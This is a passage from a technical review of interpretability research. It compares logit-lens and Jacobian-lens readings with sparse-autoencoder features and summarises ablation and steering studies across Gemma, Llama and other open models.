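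To compute lens-kurtosis, let $s_w$ be a feature's lens score for token $w$, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of these scores over the vocabulary. Then

$$\kappa=\operatorname*{mean}_{w}\left[\left(\frac{s_w-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]-3 .$$

Subtracting 3 makes $\kappa$ zero for a bell curve. The fourth power gives extreme tokens a lot of weight. If five tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 score 25 standard deviations above the mean and the rest follow a bell curve, those five raise $\kappa$ to about 19. Doubling every score leaves $\kappa$ unchanged, so it describes the shape of the reading, not its strength. It also ignores sign, so a feature that strongly suppressed a few tokens would score as high as one that promoted them.

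Gurnee and colleagues used this measure to sort SAE features. The feature for numerical limits has a $\kappa$ of 20.9, which puts it at the 99.9th percentile. It activates on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model isn't about to output "limit". It represents an abstract concept that the model could put into words but isn't at that moment.

Output features, which Gurnee and colleagues call motor features, also have high lens-kurtosis, but they become active just before the model writes a token they promote. An example would be a feature that is active only where the next word is "limit". The actual next token must be among an output feature's ten highest-scoring lens tokens in more than 10% of the feature's strongest activations.

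Features with low lens-kurtosis mostly track syntax or position in a document. Examples include the countdown-loop variable ($\kappa=0.3$), the first digit of a page range in a citation (0.5), and section headers in papers formatted in Markdown (0.3). Their top lens tokens are unrelated to what they track.

Most features have low lens-kurtosis. Gurnee and colleagues counted how many exceeded a baseline from random directions with matching covariance. The share began to rise about a third of the way through the model and peaked at about 15% of the dictionary, not counting output features. Features above the baseline activated more strongly than average but, at least in the later middle layers, less often.

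### Amplification by MLP blocks

Unless a feature acts only through the unembedding, some later component has to read it. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether MLP blocks do. For a unit direction $v$ at layer $\ell$, they fed $v$ alone into the next MLP block and compared the length of the output with the median for random directions $r$:

$$\text{gain}(v)=\frac{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v)\rVert}{\operatorname{median}_r\lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(r)\rVert}.$$

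J-lens directions had a gain near 1 in the early layers. The gain rose to about 10 between roughly 38% and 92% of the model's depth, in what Gurnee and colleagues call the workspace layers, and fell again near the output. The output directions of single neurons in the preceding MLP block had a gain near 1 throughout.

Gurnee and colleagues then divided SAE features into six groups by lens-kurtosis, from the top 1% to the bottom half, and sampled 2,000 from each. The top 1% had the highest gain, while the bottom half stayed near the random baseline. By this measure, MLP blocks respond most to the features with the sharpest lens readouts. We would expect the opposite if the lens missed most of the directions that the model uses most heavily.

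In the early workspace layers, however, the top 1% of features had a higher gain than the J-lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that the J-lens only partly captures the representations the model uses for reasoning and report. Each J-lens direction corresponds to one token, while a single SAE feature can cover "limit", "limits" and the same word in other languages, so the feature may lie closer to the direction that later components read.

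This is the clearest sign in the weights that SAE features contain something lens directions lack. But the lens reads these features best, so their advantage is a more accurate direction for a concept the lens can already name. The lens's restriction to single tokens may not fully explain this advantage. Yan and colleagues found that the J-lens's approximation errors in Qwen3-8B grew with distance from the output, so its directions may be less accurate in the early workspace layers. If the restriction is the cause, a lens with a longer word list should remove the advantage.

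### Neurons and attention heads

A block's total response doesn't show whether many neurons read a direction or only a few. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared each MLP neuron's input weights with 12,000 SAE features, 2,000 from each of six lens-kurtosis groups, to find the most closely aligned feature. If lens-kurtosis made no difference, each group would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. In the early workspace layers, the group drawn from the top 1% of features contained the best match for up to 42% of neurons, and the group from the bottom half for 6%. Output weights showed the same ordering, but most strongly in the late workspace layers. Neurons seem to read the high-kurtosis directions soon after they form and to write to them mainly later.

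Because the samples are the same size, this comparison is per feature. The full dictionary has 50 times as many features in the bottom half as in the top 1%. If the search had covered the full dictionary, low-kurtosis features might have been the best match for a much larger share of neurons.

An attention head's query and key matrices determine which positions it attends to, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. Gurnee and colleagues searched for heads that amplify a set of directions while keeping them distinct, so that "spider" at one position is copied as "spider" to another. The best 1% of heads for J-lens directions clearly outperformed the best heads for neuron directions, SAE features of intermediate lens-kurtosis, and a randomly rotated copy of the J-lens directions. Among SAE features, the group with the highest lens-kurtosis again scored highest.

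Disabling the J-lens heads removed 33% of the top 25 lens tokens at the most affected layers, compared with 14% for random heads. It changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. These heads therefore matter much more for what the lens shows at later positions than for next-token prediction.

Lens-readable directions had a large advantage over other directions in the value and output matrices, and a smaller advantage in the query and key matrices. Features that direct attention are therefore a promising place to look for effects the lens misses, especially because averaging over contexts tends to remove changes in attention patterns.

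### What the lens selects

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare the broad connections of J-space directions to the long-range connections that, in their theory, share information across the brain. But some of this connectivity follows from the way the J-lens selects directions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* shows that, for a unit direction $v$,

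$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert=a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average length of the final layer's response to $v$. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the responses agree, $\rho_\tau$ across later token positions and $\rho_c$ across contexts. The J-lens therefore favours directions that later layers amplify consistently, so a test result showing strong amplification of J-lens directions partly reflects how those directions were selected.

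The three-axis example shows that a direction the model amplifies more can be less visible to the J-lens. If the example has a single token position, $\rho_\tau=1$. A unit edit on axis 2 produces a response of length $a=\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ in every context, but the average response across contexts has length 1, so $\rho_c\approx0.32$. For axis 3, $a=\sqrt5\approx2.2$ and $\rho_c=1$, so the average response also has length 2.2. The J-lens therefore responds more than twice as strongly to axis 3 as to axis 2.

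Directions chosen without any lens can also have large effects on the final layer. In Qwen3-14B, after the first five directions on each list, the final layer's average response to the highest-variance directions matched its average response to the leading J-lens directions.

This objection is weaker against the comparison of SAE features, because the SAE learned those directions without the lens and lens-kurtosis doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores. But the sorting still uses the averaged Jacobian, so a feature whose large effects vary between contexts could end up in a low-kurtosis group.

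### Readable features in Gemma and Llama

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the logit lens to study SAE features in three open models. They call a feature semantic if it passes three tests: its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings, those ten tokens have similar embeddings, and the scores of its top 100 tokens have low entropy, meaning they are concentrated on a few tokens. For example, the top tokens of one semantic feature in Gemma-2-9B include "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust".

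None of the three measures has a natural cut-off, so Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the measure's median in a layer two thirds of the way through the model and used those values for every layer. They also tried looser and stricter percentiles. The average share of semantic features per layer was as follows.

| Model | Looser (25th percentile) | Median | Stricter (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
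| Gemma-2-2B | 50.4% | 24.0% | 9.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.5% | 25.6% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4% | 20.8% | 6.9% |

The share of readable features thus depends heavily on the threshold, which is a reason not to treat Gurnee and colleagues' 15% as a fixed property of language models. The pattern across layers was more stable. In the Gemma models, the share was high in the first and last layers and lower in between. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from almost zero in the early layers to over 50% at the last. Many early Llama features did have a clear meaning on the input side, though, because their encoder directions matched coherent groups of input tokens.

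Liu and Deng then checked whether the readings predicted real effects. At eight layers each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they ablated 100 semantic features, each on the text that activated it most. For each one, they also ablated a comparison feature that failed all three tests, was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length. They measured the change in the logit of the semantic feature's top lens token. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median effect ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features.

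The logit lens therefore identified tokens that these features do promote. The experiment is weaker evidence that the other features do little, because it measured the logit of a token chosen for the semantic feature. KL divergence over the whole vocabulary avoids that bias, and it was also much larger for semantic features, with medians of 0.016 to 0.38 compared with 0.0001 to 0.005. But the size of an ablation depends on both the feature's activation and the length of its decoder direction, and Liu and Deng matched only the length. The semantic features were at their peak activation on texts selected for them, while the comparison features only had to be active on those texts, so larger ablations may explain some of the difference.

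In the same study, Liu and Deng also looked for features that direct attention. They multiplied decoder directions by the next layer's query and key matrices and simulated how much attention each feature would give to every other feature in the dictionary. They call a feature a query specialist if it gives more than 95% of its attention to just ten others in at least one head. About 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B qualified, and about 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating a query specialist changed the head's attention far more than ablating a comparison feature, with a median ratio between 43 and 2,161 depending on the layer. For key hubs, which attract attention from several other features, the ratio was between 9 and 37. Here too, the comparison features matched the ablated features only in decoder length.

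In most layers of the Gemma models, and in the later layers of Llama, non-semantic features had higher attention scores on average than semantic ones. A feature that looks meaningless through the logit lens may therefore help determine where a head attends. However, the attention ablations did not separate readable specialists from unreadable ones, and they measured attention weights instead of the model's output. Some features that are unreadable through the logit lens might also be readable through the J-lens.

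### The low-kurtosis majority

The many features without a sharp lens reading may play a real role in the model's computation, even though they don't correspond to words the lens can show. A model needs to track loop variables and page ranges to write correct code and citations, but it has no obvious need to talk about them. Gurnee and colleagues favour this explanation, which is consistent with the models' ability to write fluent text with much of the J-space ablated.

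But some of the majority may be an artefact of the dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues caution that an SAE feature can mix J-space content with other content. Even a modest mixture can hide a nameable concept from lens-kurtosis. Suppose a decoder direction combines a sharply readable part with a part whose scores follow a bell curve, and the two sets of scores are independent. If the readable part accounts for a share $p$ of the variance in the scores and has lens-kurtosis $\kappa_1$ on its own, the mixture has

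$$\kappa=p^2\kappa_1 .$$

With $\kappa_1=20.9$, an equal mixture would have a lens-kurtosis of 5.2. If the readable part supplied a tenth of the variance, the lens-kurtosis would be 0.2, lower than for the loop variable. A reader could still recover the concept from the top tokens. In the 100,000-token illustration, the five tokens would drop from 25 to about 8 standard deviations above the mean, but the highest of the others would typically reach only 4 or 5. A count based on lens-kurtosis can therefore overstate how many features cannot be identified through the lens. This kind of mixture doesn't explain the loop variable, whose top tokens are unrelated to loops.

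An SAE with a larger dictionary may also split one concept among several features, each with only part of the concept's effect. The reconstruction objective favors features that explain variance in the activations, so some low-kurtosis features may represent patterns in the text that no later component uses.

Low gain can't identify those unused features. A gain of 1 means that the block still responds, as it would to a typical random direction. The test also covers only the next MLP block, not attention, later blocks or the direct effect on the output. It feeds in each direction by itself, but a block's response can depend on the rest of the activation, which is why Gurnee and colleagues call the measure a first approximation. For example, a loop-variable feature could act like an input to the neuron described earlier, which responds only when two features are active together. The feature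 would then have no effect until the model reached the line of code that updates the variable. An experimenter would have to ablate the feature while the model was writing that line to detect the effect.

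## Interventions on single features

Ablating the loop-variable feature would show whether it has an effect, but not whether a lens could have predicted that effect. Several studies that ablate or steer single SAE features provide evidence on how predictable such effects are and how much they vary with context.

### Lens tokens as a prediction

The simplest prediction is that amplifying a feature will promote its top logit-lens tokens. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 features each. The paper sampled 100 features from every layer, for a total of 2,600 in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger.

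For each feature, they took the 20 tokens with the highest logit-lens scores and computed an input score and an output score. As in Lee and colleagues' tests, the input score is the share of the most strongly activating tokens that appear in the list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times the largest feature activation on that prompt. They then found the listed token that the model now ranked highest. If this token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, the output score is the increase in

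$$\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p .$$

For a token near the top of the ranking, the first factor is close to 1, so the score is roughly the increase in the token's probability.

In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. For example, a feature at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B has "hair" and its variants as top tokens, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced fluent text about a girl's messy hair.

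A low output score can mean that a feature does little, or that it promotes tokens outside its list of top tokens. A feature at layer 8 is an example of the second case. Its top tokens are variants of "primary", its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. Under strong steering, the model repeated "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Later layers evidently use the feature to promote a word that often follows "primary". By the definition above, the logit lens has not missed this feature, because it shows "primary" and a reader can work out where "school" comes from.

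Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose features for steering. On 50 prompt openings, the average continuation contained 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens when they used all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The improvement also appeared among late-layer features alone, so it didn't come only from discarding early-layer features.

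This test favours the output score, because both the score and the measure of success count logit-lens tokens. A second test, on the AxBench benchmark, avoids this bias by rating whether the text expresses the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. For the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The logit lens, checked with one trial intervention, can thus identify features that steer the model towards a concept visible in their logit-lens tokens. The experiment does not show what the discarded features do.

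### Why association is not enough

Researchers often choose features by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves that data on activations and behaviour generally can't determine what intervening on a feature will do.

Suppose a researcher collects many prompts whose activations vary along axis 1 but are always 0 on axis 2. On every prompt, the logit of the answer equals $h_1$. The layers after the SAE might compute this logit as $h_1$ or as $h_1+5h_2$. The two functions agree on every prompt, so they give the same correlations, differences between groups and regression slopes. But if the researcher adds one unit along axis 2, the logit stays the same under the first function and rises by 5 under the second.

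The general proof has the same structure. Let $F$ be the function from activations to the output, and let $V$ be the space spanned by the differences between observed activations. Pick any vector $\zeta$ at right angles to $V$ and any observed activation $x_1$, and define

$$F_\zeta(x)=F(x)+\zeta^\top(x-x_1).$$

The added term is zero for every observed activation, so $F_\zeta$ fits the data exactly as well as $F$. But if an intervention changes the activation by $\bar u$ on average, its average effect under the two functions differs by $\bar u^\top\zeta$. If $\bar u$ does not lie in $V$, $\zeta$ can be chosen to give this difference any value, so the data determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect.

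The argument allows for any function that fits the data, but a real model computes only one. The argument's practical importance depends on how much of an edit lies outside $V$. In the accompanying experiments, the typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside $V$. However, each group of comparable prompts contained at most 11, so $V$ had at most ten dimensions, and a larger sample could span many more.

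In principle, the tuned lens has the same weakness as a discovery score, since it is also trained on observed activations. If those activations don't vary along some direction, training can't determine how the lens should decode that direction. The logit lens and the J-lens don't have this problem, because they use the model's weights and derivatives.

### Gradients on the actual prompt

A researcher who can run the model can measure its sensitivity directly. The gradient $\nabla F(h)$ gives the rate at which the answer's log-probability changes as the activation moves in each direction. For an edit $\Delta(h)$, the predicted average effect is

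$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)^\top\nabla F(h)\big].$$

One backward pass on a prompt gives a gradient that can be used to predict the effect of editing any feature on that prompt.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* tests this on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using an SAE at one layer of each model. The tasks include factual recall, antonyms, copying and arithmetic. The researchers selected features on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 other prompts. They compared the gradient with a linear probe, which predicts the answer's log-probability from the final-token activation's component along the feature's decoder direction.

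For 380 combinations of feature and task, they steered the feature by a quarter of a standard deviation. The median ratio of the measured effect to the gradient's prediction was between 1.000 and 1.001 in all four models. The median ratio to the probe's slope was between 0.0025 and 0.0076, so the probe typically overstated the effect by a factor of more than 100. They also ran 756 ablations. Among those that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign for 91% to 97% and the probe for 17% to 35%. Counting a prediction of zero as wrong somewhat disadvantages the probe, which often predicted zero because the feature was active only at earlier tokens.

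Association can be misleading, as one prompt shows. Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature ranked first by association barely changed that probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient closely predicted both results. The researchers chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

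The probe fails partly because features occur together. If two features always have the same activation but only the second affects the output, the first still predicts the output perfectly, even though editing it does nothing. The gradient along the first feature is correctly zero. The probe also compares different prompts, and the slope across them can differ from the model's sensitivity on any one prompt.

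A third source of error affects vocabulary lenses too. Let $f$ be a feature's activation and $g$ the gradient along its decoder direction. To a first approximation, ablating the feature has the average effect

$$-\mathbb{E}[fg]=-\mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[g]-\mathrm{Cov}(f,g).$$

A fixed reading replaces $g$ with its average, which leaves only the first term on the right. Suppose a feature is active in one context out of ten, with $f=10$, and the gradient is 2 in that context and 0 in the others. The average gradient is 0.2, so the fixed reading predicts that ablating the feature will lower the output by 2 in the active context, but the actual drop is 20. In the experiments, the covariance was larger than the product of the averages for a substantial share of the selected features.

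The J-lens can make this error because it averages over all positions, including those where the feature is inactive. Averaging only over positions where the feature is active would help, but effects of opposite sign would still cancel. The exact gradient avoids both problems. Exact Jacobians may still make lens readings noisier, as suggested earlier, because the details of one prompt can obscure what a direction generally means. But predicting an ablation on that prompt requires those details.

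The gradient still assumes a small edit. When the researchers steered by as much as a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient had the correct sign for nearly all features. At five times that strength, the measured effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features. The study also compares the gradient with probes and association scores, but not with a J-lens. It therefore shows that information from the actual prompt can matter a great deal, but not how much accuracy a J-lens would lose without it.

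### Predicting the size of an effect

The gradient above predicts the change in one chosen answer. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, predicts the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. Let $J$ be the Jacobian from the edited activation to the final layer on the actual prompt. A small edit $\Delta h$ changes the logits by approximately $\delta=W_U J\,\Delta h$, and the divergence is approximately

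$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{w\sim P}(\delta_w),$$

where the variance weights each token by its current probability. Suppose that two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and that an edit raises one logit by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2. The variance is 0.04 and the predicted divergence 0.02. If the edit raised both logits by 0.2, the variance would be zero, which is right because the probabilities wouldn't change. Statisticians call the matrix behind this formula the Fisher information.

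Picozzi tested the prediction on Pythia-410M, a small open model, with an SAE at layer 12 that keeps the 32 largest feature activations at each position. He chose features using one set of contexts and ablated them in another, where 57 were active, for a total of 303 ablations. The prediction had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for the size of the feature's activation.

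The high figure for activation size means that much of the ranking depends on how large the edit is. A rank correlation also measures only the order of the effects. In a separate test with small edits to 11 models, the formula also predicted the sizes correctly, with a median ratio of measured to predicted divergence of 1.000 and a range of 0.948 to 1.224.

Because KL divergence doesn't distinguish between tokens, Picozzi also tried to predict what share of the total probability change would fall on tokens chosen in advance. He divided the squared effect that the gradient predicts on those tokens by the predicted overall disturbance. This ratio had a rank correlation of 0.935 with the measured share, compared with 0.506 for the gradient's prediction alone. The gradient's prediction was better for the raw size of the effect on the chosen tokens, with a correlation of 0.987 compared with 0.525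 for the ratio.

Replacing $J$ in the same formula with the J-lens's average $J_\ell$ would give the lens's prediction for each ablation. The drop in accuracy would measure what the lens loses by averaging over contexts. Picozzi's experiment doesn't include this comparison, and it covers only one SAE.

### The geometry of a feature's effects

Prompt-specific gradients would have little advantage if most features had the same effect on every prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* examines how often they do in the residual stream after layer 12 of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. It compares a standard ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE that keeps a fixed number of active features, and a Matryoshka SAE that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, each with about 65,000 features.

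Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis takes up to 64 contexts in which a feature is active. In each context, it runs the later layers twice from the SAE's reconstruction, once with the feature and once without it. Both runs contain the same reconstruction error, so subtracting their logits isolates the effect of removing the feature and gives one vector of logit changes per context.

They then scale each vector to unit length, so that only its direction matters, and call the result $v_i$ for context $i$. The average cosine similarity between different contexts is

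$$C_{\text{ray}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne k}\langle v_i,v_k\rangle .$$

A value near 1 means the ablation pushes the logits in nearly the same direction every time. The researchers call this pattern a directed ray.

If a feature fails this test, the method checks for less uniform patterns in a fixed order and assigns the first label that fits. The effects might lie along one axis but point both ways, form a few separate clusters of directions, share a low-dimensional space, or vary in a low-dimensional way around an average direction. If none of these fits, the method tries a looser description, such as diffuse effects spread over many dimensions, and otherwise leaves the geometry undefined. Features with fewer than eight usable contexts get no label.

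In the three-axis example with only token A, axis 3 always affects A in the same direction, so $C_{\text{ray}}=1$. Suppose axis 2 affects A in one direction in two contexts and in the opposite direction in two others. Two of the six pairs of contexts agree and four disagree, so $C_{\text{ray}}=-1/3$, and the method would label the effects an axis. One fixed list of logit changes can describe a directed ray well, but for any other pattern it can at best describe the average.

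### Value-like and pointer-like features

A feature's role determines whether its effects should share a direction. A value-like feature represents particular information, such as Paris, wherever it occurs. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever content the prompt supplies, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. The terms come from programming, where a pointer holds the location of a value instead of the value itself.

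To find value-like features, the researchers used a test in which an intervention should change a model's answer about a city's country but not about its language or continent. An automated search selected between 2,828 and 12,900 features, depending on the SAE. To find pointer-like features, they used tasks whose answers depend on the prompt: copying from random word sequences, assigning labels defined in the prompt, and completing rules about invented words, such as "Every storpist is a". They also included translation, a mixed case because it requires vocabulary learned in training. Between 4 and 78 features qualified for each task and SAE by being active at the last token in at least 90% of examples, consistently across prompt sets.

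On prompts that Gemma normally answered correctly, ablating the selected set of nine TopK features together reduced accuracy on the labelling task to 18.4%. Ablating random sets of nine, matched for how often and how strongly they activate, left it at 93.6% on average. The selected features caused a larger drop than the random sets in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, but in the weakest case accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the random sets.

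The table shows the form of the effects when the researchers ablated features one at a time. The pointer-like column combines all three SAEs and includes the translation features. It counts a feature once for each task it was selected for.

| Form of the effects | Pointer-like | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed ray | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Low-dimensional | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
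| Axis or several clusters | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Diffuse or unresolved | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Total | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features (about 0.2%) had effects that formed a directed ray. Even a feature for France may change different logits depending on whether the sentence is about cities, languages or travel. Low-dimensional effects were much more common among value-like features (14% to 36%) than among pointer-like features. This fits the idea that a copying feature promotes "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

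These counts probably exaggerate how erratic the effects are. Scaling every effect to the same length gives negligible changes as much weight as large ones, and the cut-offs between categories are partly a matter of judgement. An undefined geometry means only that no pattern met the criteria, so the effects aren't necessarily diffuse. And because a pointer-like feature has to be active across prompts with many different answers, selecting for such features makes varied effects more likely.

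Pointer-like features are nevertheless among the best candidates for causal structure that a lens misses. They contribute to the model's answers, but their effects vary with context, so averaging over contexts would spread those effects across the vocabulary, as it does for changes in attention. The J-lens might still give a copying feature readable top tokens such as "repeat" or "same", which the study doesn't examine. Once the model has copied "apple", a lens at a later layer may also show that word, even if it misses the copying operation.

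### Single-token features

Features tied to one word are at the other extreme, and they should be easy to read with a lens. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated such features at 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. They selected features whose decoder direction matched one token's embedding much better than any other, which gave between 1 and 328 features depending on the layer. As a control for each feature, they randomly chose another from the same SAE with an average activation between half and twice that of the original.

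They used 4,096 text sequences to measure how ablating a feature changed the logit of its own token at positions where the feature was active. They also used the logit lens at the same layer to check whether the token kept a similar rank after the ablation, meaning no worse than twice its original rank.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Features whose token kept its rank |
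|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

In 178 of the 208 cases, single-token features lowered their token's logit significantly more than the controls did, but many of the effects were small. For content nouns, which made up about half of the features, the average drop was 0.063, and only 13% of features changed the logit by more than 0.1. For numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.522. There was also no particular reason to expect the random controls to affect the chosen token. With stricter controls that aligned equally well with token embeddings, the difference remained significant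 in eight of nine cases.

Ablating a GemmaScope feature in Gemma-2-2B lowered the token's final logit by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. But early ablations disturbed the logit-lens readings of later layers about seven times as much as late ablations did. Measuring only one output token would therefore underestimate what early features do.

If a token keeps its rank after a feature is ablated, Cho and colleagues interpret this as a sign of redundancy, meaning that other features at the same layer still support the token. The LlamaScope features look highly redundant by this measure, but a token would also keep its rank if the ablated feature had contributed little to it. The SAE families also differ in training data and dictionary size, and the LlamaScope results come from different models than the others.

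Comparisons within the Gemma models remove some of these differences. For 627 matched tokens, BatchTopK features had larger effects than GemmaScope features. BatchTopK makes features compete for a limited number of active slots, while GemmaScope's activation function, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold. But when Cho and colleagues varied only the activation function, JumpReLU features had the larger effects. Some other difference in training must therefore contribute to the GemmaScope result, and a feature's effect in one SAE doesn't establish how a similar feature in another SAE will behave.

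### Features that fail to activate

When an SAE's encoder fails to activate a feature, ablating that feature does nothing, even if the model uses the feature's direction. The toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. The researcher trained two SAEs on it, a good one with four active entries at a time and a poorer one with 13. He matched each true feature to the most similar decoder direction and counted the feature as recovered if their cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

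The good SAE recovered all 22 features, but two of the matching entries never activated when their feature was present. The poorer one recovered 18, and three of the matching entries never activated. In an earlier run, the poorer SAE's matching entries stayed inactive for 17 of the 22 features, but most of those matches fell below the 0.90 threshold.

All five failures among the recovered features occurred because the toy model had stored two features in opposite directions along one line and the SAE had learned a single entry for both. The SAE's encoder passes only positive values, so the entry activates for one feature and never for the other. Better training wouldn't help, since the decoder direction is already almost perfect.

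Ablating these features has no effect, because there is no activation to remove. But when the researcher steered by forcing the entry to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, the second feature's output changed strongly. In the good SAE, it changed 310 and 203 times as much as the average of the other outputs in the two cases. Projecting the direction out of the activation would also have shown that the toy model uses it.

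A separate test used a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, where the true features are unknown. The researcher estimated directions for 83 concepts, such as astronomy and law, by comparing eight prompts about each concept with eight others, and he lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the matching features never activated. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate, and the concept directions are rough.

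### Redundancy and compensation

Even when a feature activates, ablating it alone may not reveal its importance, because other features can make up for its absence. Suppose that features $x$ and $y$ both indicate a spider, each with activation 1, and that a later layer computes $\min(1,x+y)$. Ablating either feature leaves the output at 1, while ablating both reduces it to 0. The gradient with respect to each feature is also zero, because a small change to either one doesn't change the output. The joint ablations of pointer-like features are informative partly because they can affect accuracy even if no single feature is indispensable.

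Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. If removing a feature directly lowers a logit by 1 and a later attention head raises it by 0.7 in response, the experimenter measures a drop of only 0.3. The same-layer check by Cho and colleagues can't detect this because it reads the activation before any later layer runs.

A large effect doesn't show that a lens would have missed the feature. The "hair" feature promotes the same word that the logit lens gives for it, and for most single-token features, ablation lowers the logit of the feature's own token. In Liu and Deng's ablations, readable features also tended to have larger effects than unreadable ones. Choosing the features with the largest effects could therefore favour those that are already easy to read with a lens.

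## Features and lens directions compared on the same interventions

Ablating a feature can have a large effect, but ablating a lens direction for the same concept might have an equally large one. To compare them, researchers need to apply the same intervention to both, on the same prompts and with the same measure of success. The comparisons so far come close to this, but their results depend heavily on which concepts and which lens the researchers chose.

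### Steering towards a word

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared SAEs with the logit lens and the tuned lens before the J-lens existed. They treated all three as versions of one procedure. An encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of scores $z$, one per concept. The researcher edits one score, and a decoder $g$ turns the list back into an activation:

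$$z=\sigma(Dh),\qquad z'=\mathrm{Edit}(z),\qquad h'=g(z').$$

For an SAE, $D$ contains the encoder weights, $\sigma$ is ReLU or a similar function, and $g$ is the trained decoder. For the logit lens, $D$ is the unembedding $W_U$ and $\sigma$ is the identity. A lens only reads activations and has no decoder, so Bhalla and colleagues built one from a low-rank pseudoinverse of $W_U$. They did the same for the tuned lens, including its learned map.

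Steering the model towards a concept meant setting that concept's score to $\alpha$ times the largest score in the list, which makes it the strongest concept if $\alpha$ is above 1. The same $\alpha$ can mean a small edit for one method and a large one for another, so the methods were compared by the relative size of the edit, $\lVert h'-h\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$.

The comparison used GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with ten topics: beauty, chess, coffee, dogs, football, New York, pink, San Francisco, snow and yoga. Each model continued 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", for 30 tokens. An edit counted as successful if the chosen word or phrase appeared in the continuation.

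The comparison also included linear probes and steering vectors, both derived from pairs of sentences with and without the topic. For Gemma-2-2B, it included ReFT-r1, a dictionary trained on labelled concepts for use in interventions.

At a given edit size, the two lenses generally had the highest success rates, though ReFT-r1 outperformed them on Gemma-2-2B. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits. Strong edits also damaged the text, usually by making it repetitive. When the text stayed within one point of the normal coherence score, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. The other interpretability methods had a worse trade-off between success and coherence, and asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of them. A language model scored coherence, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending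 on which model wrote the text.

This result favours lenses over SAEs, but the test suited the lenses. Bhalla and colleagues chose topics that the unembedding was certain to contain, and they counted a success when the model wrote the corresponding word. The logit lens's decoder is almost ideal for this. With the full pseudoinverse, raising the score of token $w$ by an amount $\Delta$ changes the activation by

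$$h'-h=\Delta\,W_U^{\dagger}e_w,$$

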